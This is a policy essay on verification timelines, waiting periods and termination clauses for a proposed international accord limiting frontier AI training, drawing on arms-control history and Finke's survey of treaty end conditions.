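Governments have often taken years to deal with a breach. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2018) studies four long disputes. The dispute over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated a treaty on missile defences, lasted from 1983 to 1993. The dispute over Iraq's weapons lasted 12 years, and the one over North Korea's nuclear programme lasted 17. Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles continued for 16 years.

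An AI accord would allow far less time. Monitors can stop a hidden training run only if

days to detect it + days to confirm it + days to respond < length of the run

A site with 10,000 H100-class chips needs about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Suppose monitors notice such a run on day 100. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the accused government would have five days to explain and, if it accepted an inspection, another day to open the site. If the injured side then issued a 60-day ultimatum, as Washington did over the INF Treaty, the deadline would fall on day 166, with 124 days of the run left.

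After one more year of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate, the site could get the same result in 48 days. Even if monitors noticed the run on day 10, the deadline would fall on day 76, four weeks after the run had finished. Better detection would not help, because the ultimatum alone would last longer than the run. The accord would have to require the owner to switch off the chips while the two governments argued.

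Once a developer has trained and copied a model, a report of the breach "provides information, not a warning", in Daley's words. That information is still somewhat useful in the reference case, because the other side has never stopped training and can speed up.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about catching runs early, arguing that an unapproved run would be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who work inside laboratories and data centres and can question employees and examine equipment. That is plausible for declared facilities, but inspectors would have no access to facilities they don't know about.

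Another way to gain time is to delay some uses of a finished model. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The proposal is for American legislation rather than a treaty, so it would not bind China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) also supports coordination with China on safety but opposes a general pause.

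Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate is very uncertain and generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland thinks that the wait should be longer and that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown and probably a deal with China.

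If the United States and China passed matching laws, the wait would roughly cover the 66 days of checking and warning in the example above. But it would help only with models that each side knew about. Inspectors would also have to check how a company used its model internally, which is harder than counting chips.

### How treaties provide for their own end

The Korean armistice had no expiry date, and few researchers have asked whether an AI accord should have one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer provide for their own end. None of them lists conditions that would show its purpose had been achieved. They mostly set rules for a country that wants to leave before then.

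Three kinds of ending recur in the survey. Some treaties run for a fixed term. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it shortly before the original term ended. Russia later suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violations, and the treaty has since expired.

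Other treaties have no end date but let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawing country judges for itself whether the events are serious enough, and others may disagree. Many governments still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT.

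The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined the two approaches. It bound its members for about 14 years. After that, any member could end it with two years' notice and no explanation, and Japan gave notice as soon as it could.

Finke then grades seven conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. "Accuracy" is how well a condition reflects whether the danger has fallen, and "verifiability" is how clearly everyone can tell that the parties have met it. "Sovereignty" is how much freedom each government keeps, and "precedent" is how well similar conditions have worked before.

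| When the limit is relaxed | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| After a fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| After withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| When research and society are prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| When harmful AI incidents are absent | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
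| When a joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| On conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show that the conditions that are easiest to check are weak evidence of whether AI has become safe.

A council of experts could judge safety directly, but governments might not accept its view of which dangers matter or how much risk is tolerable. The parties could instead ask it whether researchers had solved particular technical problems. Even that can be hard to establish. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

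Companies would also try to meet the letter of any condition, because they would profit from meeting it. A condition based on incidents has the opposite weakness, since anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident.

### Five years and four months' notice

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the accord by two years or let it lapse. A party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

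Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how long it takes to build a data centre. A country outside the accord might obtain enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre to house them. Members would need to be free of the limit before that country could overtake them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four months. The notice period would need to change if construction became faster. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

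This reasoning is about protecting the country that leaves, but the country that stays also needs protection, and a longer notice period is better for that. A government that withdraws from an AI accord already has data centres, and 100,000 H100-class chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. After a halt, the other side might need more than four months to restart its own programme. But in the reference case, where neither side has stopped training, four months seems reasonable as long as inspections continue until the last day.

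### A fixed term or regular revision?

Governments can accept a fixed term more easily than a permanent commitment, particularly when their views of AI may change within a year or two. An expiry date also forces them to review the accord.

The drawback of a fixed term is that each side can prepare for the day the limits end. If AI developers expect no renewal, they can buy chips, collect data and plan large training runs to start as soon as the term is over. Companies that want the accord to lapse also know when to lobby against it.

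Cheating becomes more tempting as the accord's expiry date approaches, because there is less of the accord left to lose. Suppose a secret run is worth 12 units, and the only penalty for discovery is losing the rest of the accord, worth one unit a month. To deter cheating, monitors need a 25 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time with three years left, 50 per cent with one year left and 80 per cent with three months left. A credible prospect of renewal would reduce this effect. Governments can also keep to limits informally after a term ends, as the superpowers did with SALT I, but either side can then stop at any time.

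An open-ended accord avoids the deadline, but its members must revise its limits regularly to keep them useful. The Vienna Convention lets a party withdraw over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it. Everyone negotiating an AI accord already expects algorithms to improve, so a party could not withdraw on those grounds when better algorithms made a threshold outdated. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows changes to its thresholds after it takes effect and requires only a small number of governments to approve them. In an accord with only two members, however, either could block every change.

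The accord therefore has to specify what happens when a review fails. If the old threshold stays in place, the government that benefits from its erosion has no reason to negotiate. If the threshold keeps falling on an agreed schedule, a government that wants a looser limit has to offer something in return.

Different parts of an accord could also last for different periods. Declarations and inspections don't restrict either side's research, so governments could reasonably accept them without an end date, subject to a yearly review and a right to withdraw. A cap or a halt requires a much greater sacrifice and is harder to promise indefinitely. A five-year term would suit it better, with renewal talks starting at least two years before the end and inspections continuing if the talks failed.
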